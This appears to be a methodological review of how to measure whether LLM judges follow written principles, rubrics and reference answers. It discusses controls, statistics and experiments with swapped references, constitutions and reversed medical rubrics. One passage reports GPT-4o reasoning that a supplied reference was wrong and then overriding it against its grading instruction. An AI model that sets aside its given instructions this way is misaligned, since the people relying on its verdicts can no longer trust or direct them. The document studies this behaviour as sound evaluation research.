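*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for accidental changes by rewriting each answer twice. In an invented example, a violent answer full of typing errors has a reward of 2.0. A rewriter removes the violence but also fixes the typing errors, and the reward rises to 3.0. A second rewrite restores the violence but leaves the spelling correct, and the reward falls to 2.6. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of 1.0 for the principle, but most of that came from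 the spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.4. The method is accurate on average if the rewriter makes the same sort of accidental changes in both directions, and if the effect of those changes on the reward doesn't depend on the quality under test.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a different safeguard, adding the behaviour to the weaker answer and removing it from the stronger one. The evidence is better if the reward moves in the expected direction after both edits.

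A judge that compares answers can receive the two rewrites as A and B, in both orders and without a principle. If it picks the less violent version in 92 of 100 pairs, its default preference is already close to the violence principle. If it picks the shorter version in only 20 of 100, its default preference conflicts with the brevity principle. The second result is harder to interpret because shortening an answer usually removes content, and the judge may have picked the longer version for that content. This test can provide evidence that the judge already agrees with a principle, but it can't show whether the judge ignores written principles, because it doesn't include one.

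### Who decides what the principle requires

Somebody has to decide whether the principle applies to each case and, if so, which verdict it requires. *PReMISE* (2026) treats the first question separately, by asking a language model whether a response to the request could demonstrably succeed or fail on the rubric. An answer about boiling an egg could hardly do either under the violence principle. In a test for neglect, people should answer this question instead, and they should also choose the required verdict before they see any of the judge's verdicts.

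If the judge or a related model did this work, its default would influence the answer key. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are really divergence cases, and a model from the same family labels 10 of them the way the judge's default would. The researcher then finds only 10 and underestimates D by half. The missing 10 are probably those where the shared default is strongest and the judge is least likely to follow the principle, so the estimate of U will be too high. Both mistakes make neglect look like redundancy. Models also tend to favour their own outputs, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this tendency in judges that mark answers criterion by criterion.

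For the PrincipleBench test in *RLBFF* (2025), people recorded whether each answer had a given fault, such as repetition or missing information. The researchers kept only pairs in which one answer satisfied the principle and the other didn't, and counted a judge as correct only if it chose the one that satisfied the principle in both presentation orders.

Human labels depend on who provides them. Pan and colleagues derived verdicts from people's ratings on separate criteria and compared them with individual raters' overall choices. Verdicts derived from a rater's own ratings contradicted that rater's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, while verdicts derived from other people's average ratings did so in 28.8%. At least two people should therefore label each case independently, and the researcher should separately analyse the cases on which they disagree. A judge that departs from one rater's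 reading of an unclear principle has not necessarily ignored the principle.

A statistic computed without labels may depend more on the cases than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers against checklists. A standard reliability coefficient computed from its marks was 0.522, and the same coefficient computed from the correct marks, which contain no judging errors, was 0.523. In simulations, changing only the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same.

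Zhu recommends reporting an error-free scorer's value alongside the judge's, which would also help with flip rates. A judge that always followed the principle would have a flip rate equal to D. In the earlier example, the judge's flip rate of 5% was equal to D for the violence principle, but only a tenth of D for the brevity principle.

### Finding or making divergence cases

The researcher can select divergence cases from a sample of ordinary data that people have labelled. These cases are the most realistic, and only an ordinary sample shows how common divergence is. But they are rare if the judge mostly shares the principle, and many will be close calls, which can inflate uptake.

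Writing new pairs gives the researcher as many cases as the budget allows. For the violence principle, a writer could produce more thriller scenes with and without a usable recipe, and make the version with the recipe better written so that the default favours it. The scenes may become so contrived that the results don't carry over to ordinary requests. The two answers may also differ in ways the writer didn't intend. Usami and colleagues limited differences in length by accepting only pairs within 20 words and 25% of each other. If the writer keeps only pairs on which the default is wrong, the set can be used to estimate U but not D.

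It also helps to test whether a second judge can apply the principle to the new pairs. If that judge moves to the required verdict with the principle but not with the placebo, the wording is clear enough to use, and the researcher can't attribute the first judge's low uptake to the cases. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check with other models. They trusted a high score without a skill only if at least one other model did better with the skill, and nearly half of the high scores failed this condition.

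The easiest option is to reverse the principle, for example to "choose the answer more likely to help someone commit violence". This turns every agreement case into a divergence case, and the human labels can be reused with the verdicts swapped. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, did something similar with ordinary tasks, asking models for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the right number. They counted failures only on questions the model got right under normal instructions. Otherwise, a model that didn't know the answer could pick an incorrect option by mistake and appear to follow the instruction.

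Reversing a principle can mislead the researcher, because the judge may resist the new principle for looking absurd or harmful. A judge that won't reward help with violence even when told to is probably behaving as its developer wants, and its refusal is poor evidence that it would ignore the original principle. Reversal is safer with a neutral principle such as brevity. "Choose the longer answer" is an ordinary instruction, and it would turn the 50 agreement cases for the brevity principle into divergence cases. For the violence principle, the researcher should also write new pairs. If the judge follows the original principle on those pairs but resists the reversed one, it was resisting the content of the reversed principle.

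### Agreement cases as a control

A case can't show that a judge follows a principle if the judge would reach the same verdict without it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, excludes formatting instructions from one measure for this reason. If an instruction asked for a format the model already tended to use, the measure would count that instruction as chosen even if the model had not read it.

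The test should still include agreement cases, because they show when a principle has confused the judge. Suppose a long and badly written principle causes a judge to pick answers at random. On 100 divergence cases it will give the required verdict about 50 times, so uptake will appear to be 50%. But it will also get about 50 of 100 agreement cases wrong. A judge that really followed the principle half the time would still get nearly all the agreement cases right. Cases outside the principle's scope, such as the boiled egg, serve the same purpose.

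### Why the default needs fresh runs

If the researcher picks divergence cases from a single default run, random variation in the judge's verdicts can look like uptake. Suppose a principle has no effect on a judge, and the researcher tests it on 1,000 ordinary pairs. On 900 of them, the judge always gives the verdict the principle requires. The other 100 are close calls, and on those it does so 70% of the time.

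In one default run, about 30 of the close calls come out against the principle, and the researcher selects those 30 as divergence cases. The researcher then adds the principle and runs them again. The judge ignores it but still gives the required verdict on 21 of the 30. The principle appears to have changed 70% of the verdicts, but fresh runs without it would also give the required verdict on about 21 cases, so comparing against those runs would remove the apparent effect.

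This is *regression to the mean*, in which cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) selected combinations of coding agent and task that scored at least 0.8 without a skill. In the runs used for the selection, adding the skill seemed to lower the scores of these combinations by 16.1 points. In runs held back from the selection, it lowered them by 0.5 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

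The remedy is to select cases with one set of runs and measure uptake with another. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang did this for the tenth of questions that irrelevant text harmed most. For GPT-5.5 on one test, the estimated loss was 20.6 points when they selected questions and measured the loss with the same runs, and 12.0 when they used a separate half of the runs for each. They also swapped the halves and averaged the two results, so that every run contributed to the measurement.

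The rule of 8 wins in 10 runs also helps, because a close call like the one in the example would go against the principle in at least 8 of 10 runs only about once in 600 sets of runs. But the rule excludes real close calls, where a principle may have most of its influence, so the researcher should report those separately.

A judge without any jitter gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt, but adding any sentence to the prompt may still change a close call. The placebo runs will detect this sensitivity, which fresh runs without a principle would miss. It also makes sense to interleave the runs from all the arms, because the company that serves the model may change something between Monday's default runs and Friday's runs with the principle.

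A researcher can also check the whole procedure by shuffling the "principle" and "placebo" labels within each case and repeating the analysis. Shuffling removes any real effect, so any uptake that remains on average is a product of the method. Zhang and Long ran this check by shuffling the labels that showed which runs had used a skill. A rule for deciding when to load skills had seemed to gain 2.9 points on the real data, but it gained 4.5 on the shuffled data.

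### How many cases are enough

For n divergence cases, the usual 95% margin of error on uptake is

margin = 1.96 × √(U × (1 − U) ÷ n)

Suppose the researcher labels 500 ordinary pairs and 4% of them, or 20, are divergence cases. If the judge follows the principle on half of those 20, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 20), or about 22 points, so true uptake could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With 200 divergence cases built for the test, the margin is about 7 points. The researcher would have to label about 5,000 ordinary pairs to find that many.

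The formula is unreliable for small samples, and Ayyagari cites earlier work showing that it can greatly understate the uncertainty. When the count is zero, it wrongly gives a margin of zero. The exact method that Usami and colleagues use for their null tests avoids this. If a judge follows the principle in none of 20 cases, its true uptake could still be as high as 14%.

Running the 20 cases ten times each gives 200 verdicts, which show more precisely what the judge does on those cases but not what it does on others. Ayyagari found that uncertainty about the order of neighbouring models on judge-based leaderboards came mainly from the limited sample of requests, not from changes between runs. Once there are enough runs to establish the default, the money is better spent on more cases.

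Net uptake is less certain than uptake because the placebo share has its own error. If the judge gives the required verdict on 50% of 200 cases with the principle and on 10% with the placebo, the difference is 40 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if we treat the two arms as independent.

The 500 ordinary pairs are still worth labelling because they estimate D quite well, at 4% with a margin of less than 2 points. The researcher can then take D from the ordinary pairs and U from the built cases, and use them to predict how often the principle changes ordinary verdicts. If D is 4% and net uptake is 50 points, the principle should change about 2% of ordinary verdicts beyond what the placebo changes. A very different result would suggest that the built cases are much easier or harder than natural ones.

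### Reading the results

The researcher should decide in advance how much uptake counts as following the principle, because a statistically non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. In *The Copy Ceiling*, the difference between relevant and irrelevant background text was not significant, but the data were also compatible with an effect of nearly half a point on the rating scale. A result should count as undecided if its interval includes both negligible and substantial uptake.

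The table applies all this to the running example, using invented figures. "Default against" is the share of ordinary pairs where the default differs from the required verdict. "Edited answers" is how often the judge, given no principle, prefers the version that fits the principle better. "Built cases" is how often the judge gives the required verdict on new divergence cases, first with the placebo and then with the principle. "Control" is the share of agreement cases where the judge abandons the correct verdict. There are 200 built cases unless the table gives a different number.

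| Principle | Default against | Edited answers | Built cases | Control | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 4% | 92% | 5% → 88% | 1% | Redundancy on ordinary pairs; the judge follows the principle when its default differs |
| Brevity | 50% | 20% | 6% → 15% | 1% | Neglect |
| Violence | 4% | 92% | 5% → 9% | 1% | Mixture: redundancy on ordinary pairs, neglect on the built ones |
| Brevity | 50% | 20% | Close calls 30% → 85%; firm preferences 1% → 8% | 2% | Mixture: the principle settles close calls, but the judge neglects it when its preference is firm |
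| Brevity | 50% | 20% | 6% → 52% | 47% | Undecided: the judge may be choosing at random |
| Violence | 4% | 92% | 2 of 20 → 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Undecided: the true difference could be anything from about 0 to 50 points |
| Violence, reversed version only | 4% | 92% | 3% → 6% | Not run | Undecided: the judge may be resisting a harmful instruction |

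## What do judges do when the principle contradicts their default?

Factual questions are useful for detecting neglect because a researcher can find out what a judge believes by asking it. Suppose a judge knows that Shere Khan is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but the answer key in the prompt gives a different name. The researcher then knows both the judge's default verdict on any answer and the verdict the prompt requires, without having to interpret a principle.

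*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges in this situation. Two other experiments test principles more like those people write into a constitution, but what they measured is less clear.

### Grading with the wrong answer key

Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a one-sentence candidate answer, and had to mark the candidate correct or incorrect according to the reference. The principle here is the instruction to go by the reference, and the judge's default is to go by its own knowledge. The questions came from four public datasets, 1,000 from each of three and 452 from the fourth.

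For each question, Lee and colleagues prepared a second, wrong reference, and had GPT-4o write a candidate to match each of the two. In one of their examples, the wrong reference is the actor Bing Russell:

| Reference | Candidate | Required verdict | Verdict from knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | Incorrect |
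| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | Correct |

The rows with the original reference are agreement cases, and the rows with the swapped reference are divergence cases. The main measure compares accuracy on the two:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% on both, a gap of zero. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would score 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

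In a *random swap*, the wrong reference is another answer from the same dataset that names the same type of thing, so a person replaces a person and a number replaces a number. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that could pass for a right one. These are the results on SciQ, a set of school-style science questions:

| Judge | Random swap: original → swapped | Plausible swap: original → swapped |
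|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's score by 37.3 points, while GPT-5's fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.5% to 69.7%, and its thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 98.7% to 91.5%.

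SciQ gives a cleaner test than NQ-Open, because the swapped rows are divergence cases only if the judge's own answer matches the original reference. If its answer matches neither reference, the judge will reject the original answer anyway and will seem to have followed the swapped reference. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the dataset's on 96 of the 1,000 SciQ questions and 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions.

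With random swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30.4 points, more than the 23.7 lost by the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on what they learned in training.

### What an accuracy of 49.8% conceals

GPT-4o's 49.8% looks like the score of a judge tossing a coin. It is also much too high for a judge that ignores the reference, since that judge would score close to zero. The average combines two very different figures, one for accepting the wrong answer that matches the swapped reference and one for rejecting the true answer that doesn't. For random swaps on SciQ, they are:

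| Judge | Accepts the matching wrong answer, as required | Rejects the true answer, as required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

If we treat both columns as uptake, GPT-4o's uptake is 85.5% when following the swapped reference means rejecting the true answer, and 14% when it means accepting a false one. The reference had a large effect, since GPT-4o normally accepts the true answer. To be accepted, a candidate generally had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge.

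The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B made nearly the opposite mistakes from the version without thinking. It accepted most candidates that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge. The two versions had similar overall accuracy, at 58.3% with thinking and 54.7% without. Of the judges in the table, Qwen-2.5-72B comes closest to simply ignoring the reference, because it accepted the true answer more than three-quarters of the time when the reference contradicted it.

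If these judges were used to score a model, GPT-4o with a faulty answer key would fail nearly everything, while the small thinking judge would pass nearly everything. Average accuracy would hide this difference, because both judges would look equally and moderately weak.

One could also question whether the judge should follow a wrong key. A human examiner who found "Bing Russell" in the marking scheme would probably contact the exam board, but a judge that can return only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot report the problem. Lee and colleagues reply that the judge's job is to assess the candidate against the supplied reference, even when the judge would have answered differently, and that facts change after a model's training ends. An up-to-date reference may therefore look as wrong to an older judge as an absurd one.

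### How strongly the judge disagrees

The plausible swaps show that how much a judge follows the reference depends on how badly it conflicts with what the judge knows. The questions and the judge's belief in the true answer are almost the same as in the random swaps. Only the reference changes, from an absurd answer to a plausible wrong one, and GPT-4o's loss on SciQ falls from 48.7 points to 22.0.

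Lee and colleagues also varied how much the judge had likely learned about the swapped name. They took the 50 people with the most Wikipedia page views in one dataset and the 50 with the fewest, and used their names as wrong reference answers to questions about people. Famous names produced larger gaps in every judge. A judge has learned many facts that rule out Elizabeth II as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper, but it may simply accept a reference that names someone it has learned little about.

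The gap also shrinks when the judge has less reason to be sure of the original answer. In one dataset that sorts questions by how fast the facts change, judges followed the swapped reference more readily on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones. These questions may also differ in other ways, such as how easily a wrong answer fits them, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between random and plausible swaps.

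Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether safety judges use short explanations of the slang and recent events mentioned in users' requests. The judges changed their verdicts more often on requests whose words were rare in web text, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how little the judges already knew. On English requests that relied on terms from after July 2024, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which measures how well they identified unsafe requests, by 0.06. The explanations gave no consistent benefit on a multilingual set, where the judges probably knew most of the terms.

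This is a reason to report uptake separately for close calls and firm preferences. Fame and recency are only proxies for how strongly a model holds a belief. When a judge compares answers, the researcher can measure the strength of its preference more directly, using either the probability it gives its default verdict or how many of ten default runs agree.

### When the reference matches the judge's belief

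In another kind of swap, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly, selected those where its answer differed from the dataset's, and used its answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared. They conclude that judges can follow the grading procedure when the reference doesn't contradict their own answers, so the failures elsewhere are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the task.

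The judges' success with these swapped references is weak evidence that they used them. Every one of these references agrees with the judges' default, so a judge could also score 100% without the reference.

The more informative questions are those where the original reference contradicts the judge's own answer. On these, a judge relying only on its own answer would score about 0% with the original reference and 100% with the swapped one. The judges' actual accuracies were nearly equal. If both were also high, as the paper's account of reliable grading implies, the judges must have followed the original reference on many questions they would have answered differently.

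That complicates the claim that a judge overrides any reference it disagrees with. Many of these disagreements were probably mild. Asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the dataset had "separationism", and few judges would insist on the first word over the second. A judge that had guessed wrongly might also recognise the right answer on seeing it. In both situations, the judge can easily give up its default.

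### Attempts to fix it with a better prompt

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows the accuracy gap on SciQ in percentage points (smaller is better).

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
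| Written reasoning, majority of several samples | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The blunt instruction helped most with random swaps, but it left a large gap. Written reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps but widened it for random ones, and two of the other datasets showed the same pattern. On PopQA, however, written reasoning also reduced the gap for random swaps, from 27.1 to 15.7. Many PopQA questions are "who" questions, so a random person is at least the right kind of answer.

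The researchers also read GPT-4o's reasoning on 50 random swaps that it had judged correctly under the standard prompt but got wrong once it reasoned. In all 50, it openly overrode the reference. In the Mowgli case, it said that the reference was wrong, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and then marked the candidate incorrect. Because the researchers chose only cases that had gone wrong, the sample doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that a judge can ignore an instruction after reading it and working out exactly how it conflicts with its own view.

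This doesn't contradict the result for Qwen-3-30B, whose thinking version did far better than its ordinary version, because asking a model to write out some reasoning is different from training it to reason. GPT-4o's written reasoning seems to have defended its default judgment. The thinking models had been trained to work through a problem before answering, and their training may have differed in other ways too. These results support choosing a judge that was trained to reason, but they give little support for adding "think step by step" to the prompt of one that wasn't.

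### Constitutions for and against the judge's taste

A reference answer is a limited kind of principle because it only gives the correct name. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses principles about what makes an answer good. The method reverses the usual procedure by deriving these principles from existing records of people's choices. A language model reads pairs of answers and the choice someone made between them, then proposes principles that could explain the choice. The method merges near-duplicates, tests which principles help a judge reproduce the choices, and keeps the best few as a constitution. To check the result, the researchers compared a judge given the constitution with a default judge that picked the answer it considered best.

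The models are old, but the comparison is still useful because it included some sets of choices that agreed with the judge's default and others that opposed it. Each set had 30 pairs, and the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures are averages over six runs of the whole procedure.

| Choices in the data | Default judge agrees | Judge with constitution agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
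| The same pairs with the choices reversed | 0% | 84% |
| Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 38% | 87% |

The first set has no divergence cases, so D is zero and a constitution can't improve any verdicts. About 8% of verdicts changed, all for the worse. In the reversed set, every pair is a divergence case, and the same judge followed the constitution on 84% of them. The constitution therefore had little effect on the first set because it was redundant. Some of the 8% may even have changed because the judge obeyed the prompt, which told it to choose randomly if no rule applied.

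The 84% probably overestimates how often judges take up a written principle. The method used the same 30 pairs to build and test each constitution, and kept only principles that had already helped the judge reproduce the choices. A principle that the judge resisted would tend to be dropped before the final test, whereas principles written for a real constitution don't go through this filter. Without the testing and filtering, agreement on the reversed set fell to 31%, though some of that drop must come from principles that were wrong about the choices.

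A harder test used human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, again reversed, with 65 pairs for building the constitution and 65 new ones for testing it. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% by default to 66% with the constitution. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same constitutions, rose only from 36% to 39%. GPT-4o could apply the principles, so they can't have been too vague to use, and it seems more likely that GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored them or was unable to apply them. Two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models scored in between when given the most successful of these constitutions, with Opus rising from 24% to 59% and Haiku from 37% to 60%.

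The contrast for GPT-3.5 was milder in a larger repeat with 324 test pairs, where it rose from 46% to 54%, compared with 34% to 61% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 had also followed a reversed constitution well on the artificial pairs. The answers in those pairs differ in an obvious way, such as one being rude, whereas two ordinary answers may differ in many small ways, and the constitution may cover only a few of them.

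### Two groups with different preferences

Reversing every choice produces rather perverse principles. Findeis and colleagues also tested preferences that real people hold, using PRISM, a collection of choices by people from many countries. Group A were born in one region and tended to prefer answers from the model Mistral 7B. Group B were born elsewhere and tended to dislike answers from Llama 2 7B. The researchers took 30 choices from group A and 80 from group B, built constitutions for each group, and had GPT-4o judge both sets. Group A's constitutions mostly favored concise answers, while group B's often favored more detail.

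| Whose choices | Group A's constitution | Default | Group B's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| Group B | 38% | 57% | 61% |

When group B's constitution replaced group A's, GPT-4o's agreement with group A fell by 27 percentage points. Each changed verdict can affect agreement on only one pair, so at least 27% of the verdicts must have changed, and GPT-4o was clearly responding to the text.

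The 50% needs some caution, because the prompt for this experiment told the judge to choose randomly if the rules didn't apply and not to follow its own opinion. A judge that found nothing relevant in group B's constitution and chose randomly would also agree with group A half the time, so the fall from 58% to 50% might only mean that the judge had dropped its default. The 38% in the second row is stronger evidence, because random choices would give about 50%. To get well below that, the judge has to apply group A's principles to people who want something else.

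Group B's constitution improved agreement by only 4 points over the default. If group B's taste for detail resembles GPT-4o's, the constitution may have required much the same verdicts as the default. But the default agreed with only 57% of group B's choices, so the constitution evidently left many of those choices unexplained. Agreement here is measured against people's choices, which may differ from the verdicts the constitution requires. Human labels for those required verdicts would help show whether the constitution repeats the default or fails to capture the group's preferences.

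The sample is also small. The gain from 58% to 77% is about six of the 30 pairs, and the researchers built the constitutions from those same pairs because they had too few to hold any back. The result is good evidence that ordinary preferences about length and detail could change GPT-4o's judgments, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

### Reversing a health rubric

The most discouraging figures come from a medical test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026). The test used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. The judge reads a conversation, a model's answer and one rubric item, and decides whether the answer satisfies that item. The researchers took 1,000 conversations, had another model reverse the meaning of each rubric item, and ran the judge again on the same answers. They expected every verdict to change,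 but only 16.8% did for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

This is weaker evidence of large-scale neglect than it appears, because both models involved were small. Mistral 7B wrote the reversed rubrics, and Qwen2.5 7B judged the answers.

A reversed rubric item can look like the opposite of the original without being its exact negation. Suppose, as an invented example, that an item requires the answer to state the correct starting dose of a drug. If the reversed item is "does not state the correct starting dose", every answer satisfies exactly one of the two versions, so the correct verdict has to change. If it is "states an incorrect starting dose", an answer that mentions no dose fails both, and a judge that returns "violated" twice is right. The researchers checked the pairs by hand for reversed meaning, but could have missed a pair like this second one.

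The detailed counts fit this explanation uncomfortably well:

| Verdicts under the two versions | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, counting each direction separately | 125 + 43 | 252 + 70 |
| Satisfied both times | 8 | 31 |
| Violated both times | 824 | 646 |

Nearly all the unchanged verdicts are "violated". The judge passed only 8 of Gemma's answers under both versions of the rubric. Of the answers that passed under the original, at least 43 of 51 (84%) failed under the reversed one, whichever direction each count refers to. For Llama's answers, the minimum is 70 of 101 (69%). A judge that ignored the rubric would have kept passing them.

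Most of the answers that failed the original rubric also failed the reversed one. Either they satisfied neither version, or the judge defaults to "violated" in unclear cases. We would need human verdicts under the reversed rubrics to know which, and without them we don't know how many of the 1,000 items were divergence cases.

In a control experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the rubric fixed and had Mistral 7B write one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7%, and did the reverse in 17.8%. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would produce each result 25% of the time. Because the experiment didn't reverse the principle, the problem must lie in the answers or in the judge's ability to apply a rubric that has no obvious conflict with its default.

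The researchers also report using a temperature of 1.0 for all their model queries and don't mention repeating any prompt, so some of the changes in the reversal test may be random variation. The experiment is a good reason not to use a 7-billion-parameter judge for medical rubrics, but it doesn't show that capable judges ignore reversed criteria.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

In the same study, Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the rubric item alone, without the conversation or the answer. If verdicts depended only on how well each answer met its rubric, and every rubric were equally easy to meet, this should be impossible.

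Most verdicts are the same, so a classifier could reach about 89% accuracy on Gemma's answers by always predicting the more common verdict. The researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "satisfied" and "violated" items and would be 50% for that strategy. Their classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Rubrics that led to failure tended to be longer and more often contained words like "fail" and "not".

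The judge may have learned to react to such phrasing, or some rubric items may be harder to meet than others. Even with a conscientious judge, an item requiring the exact paediatric dose of an uncommon drug will usually fail, and one requiring a polite tone will usually pass, so the verdict can often be predicted without reading the response. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the result, so they added the reversal experiments.

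A better check would be to train the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts about the same answers. If it predicted the clinicians' verdicts as well as the judge's, the rubric text would only indicate how hard each item is. If it predicted the judge's verdicts much better, the judge would probably be relying on the rubric's wording. High predictability would still not show whether the judge neglects the rubric, since a judge influenced by the word "fail" is at least responding to something in it.

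### From facts to values

The experiment with swapped references has the cleanest design of the three, but its numbers don't transfer directly to value principles. Comparing a candidate with a reference mostly means matching names, while applying the violence principle requires judging what would help someone do harm. A judge could be much better at the first task than the second. A judge also has grounds to treat a wrong reference as a mistake, because it is false. A judge that prefers long answers can't correct "Choose the shorter answer" in the same way, because that instruction isn't false.

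Values also differ in how firmly training has fixed them. Developers deliberately train models to keep certain judgements about harm even when a user asks them not to, but they don't train models to defend facts such as who Mowgli's enemy is. We should therefore expect tests that use facts to underestimate how much judges resist principles that contradict their defaults on safety, and perhaps to overestimate how much they resist on style.

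The safety results of Alloula and colleagues support the first half of that claim. Their 13 judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly kept their defaults when the safety definition changed, although most could apply the absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe. But when the requests were harmful and unrelated to sport, which the rule counts as safe, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% wrong. The rule was just as simple as before, but the verdict it required conflicted more strongly with the judges' defaults. The results for the changed definitions are averages that include specialised safety judges and some small models, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 did by itself.

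Results differ for values outside safety. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), Ghate, Liu and colleagues gave six models a profile of a user's values and preferred style, based on the World Values Survey, and asked which of two answers the user would prefer. By default, the models favoured secular answers over traditional ones, and most also favoured longer answers. Yet they did only 1 to 2 points worse for traditional users than for secular ones, which suggests that contradicting a default was not the main obstacle.

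The bigger problem was finding the relevant line. The full profile had about 200 statements about values, and with all of them in the prompt, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, but this is partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just those statements. A judge that misses the one relevant line among 200 keeps its default and appears to neglect the principle. A shorter prompt would help that judge, but not one that reads the principle and overrides it. Long constitutions could easily produce the same mistake.

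Ghate and colleagues also had the models choose between an answer that fitted the user's values and one that fitted the user's preferred style. The models chose the style about 33 percentage points more often. Having too many value statements to take in doesn't fully explain this, because a bias towards style remained when the profile had four statements of each kind. The models weren't neglecting a written principle, because the prompt didn't say whether values or style should matter more, and they had to use some priority of their own.

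Newer models seem to have improved most where the instruction is explicit and they have no strong reason to resist it. GPT-5 nearly always followed a false reference, and the reasoning models tested by Pan and colleagues almost never broke an explicit rule about conflicting criteria. Pan and colleagues also found that reasoning couldn't supply a trade-off the instructions had left out. The newest judge in the experiments with swapped references, constitutions and health rubrics was GPT-5, from August 2025, so these results may well understate what current judges can do.

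The natural next experiment on value principles would give a current judge the four combinations that Lee and colleagues applied to facts, once with the brevity principle and its reversal and once with a principle about harm. This would show whether the judge generally resists principles that contradict its default, or does so only on subjects where its developer trained it to.

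## How do you separate a response to meaning from a response to wording?

If a researcher replaces "choose the shorter answer" with "choose the longer answer", a judge that follows principles should reverse its verdict on every pair with a clear difference in length. If the researcher instead rewords the original as "pick whichever answer uses fewer words", no verdict should change. A flip rate only measures how many verdicts changed, so its meaning depends on the edit. A rate of 30% would be far too low after the reversal and far too high after the rewording.

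Combining the results of the two edits hides whether the judge is responding to meaning or to wording. Suppose a researcher tests the same 100 pairs with the principle reversed and again with it reworded, and finds 50 changed verdicts out of 200. The judge could have changed 50 verdicts after the reversal and none after the rewording, or 25 after each. In the second case, it reacts to a synonym as much as to the opposite instruction.

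Edits to meaning and edits to wording therefore need separate scores. *Meaning sensitivity* is how often the verdict changes correctly when the principle's meaning changes. *Wording stability* is how often the verdict stays the same when someone rewords the principle without changing its meaning.

### Why one score isn't enough

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, worked out the logic of measuring both. They keep the criterion fixed and edit the text that the judge is marking. Some of their edits leave the correct verdict as it was, and others change it. They then compute two rates:

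S = (verdicts that stay the same) ÷ (edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged)

R = (verdicts that change) ÷ (edits that change the correct verdict)

A perfect judge has S = 1 and R = 1. A judge can score 1 on just one of these without understanding the criterion, or even reading it. One that always returns "acceptable" has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

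Chen and colleagues prove that neither rate limits the other. For any two values s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and change it with probability r after an edit that matters. No edit is of both kinds, so the two probabilities can be set independently, and every combination of S and R is possible.

The proof shows that evidence of stability can't replace evidence of sensitivity. It doesn't show that every combination of the two occurs in practice, because the imaginary judge needs information that real judges aren't given, namely which kind of edit has been made. Most research on judges' biases has measured only stability, by checking whether verdicts change when an answer gets longer or gains bullet points.

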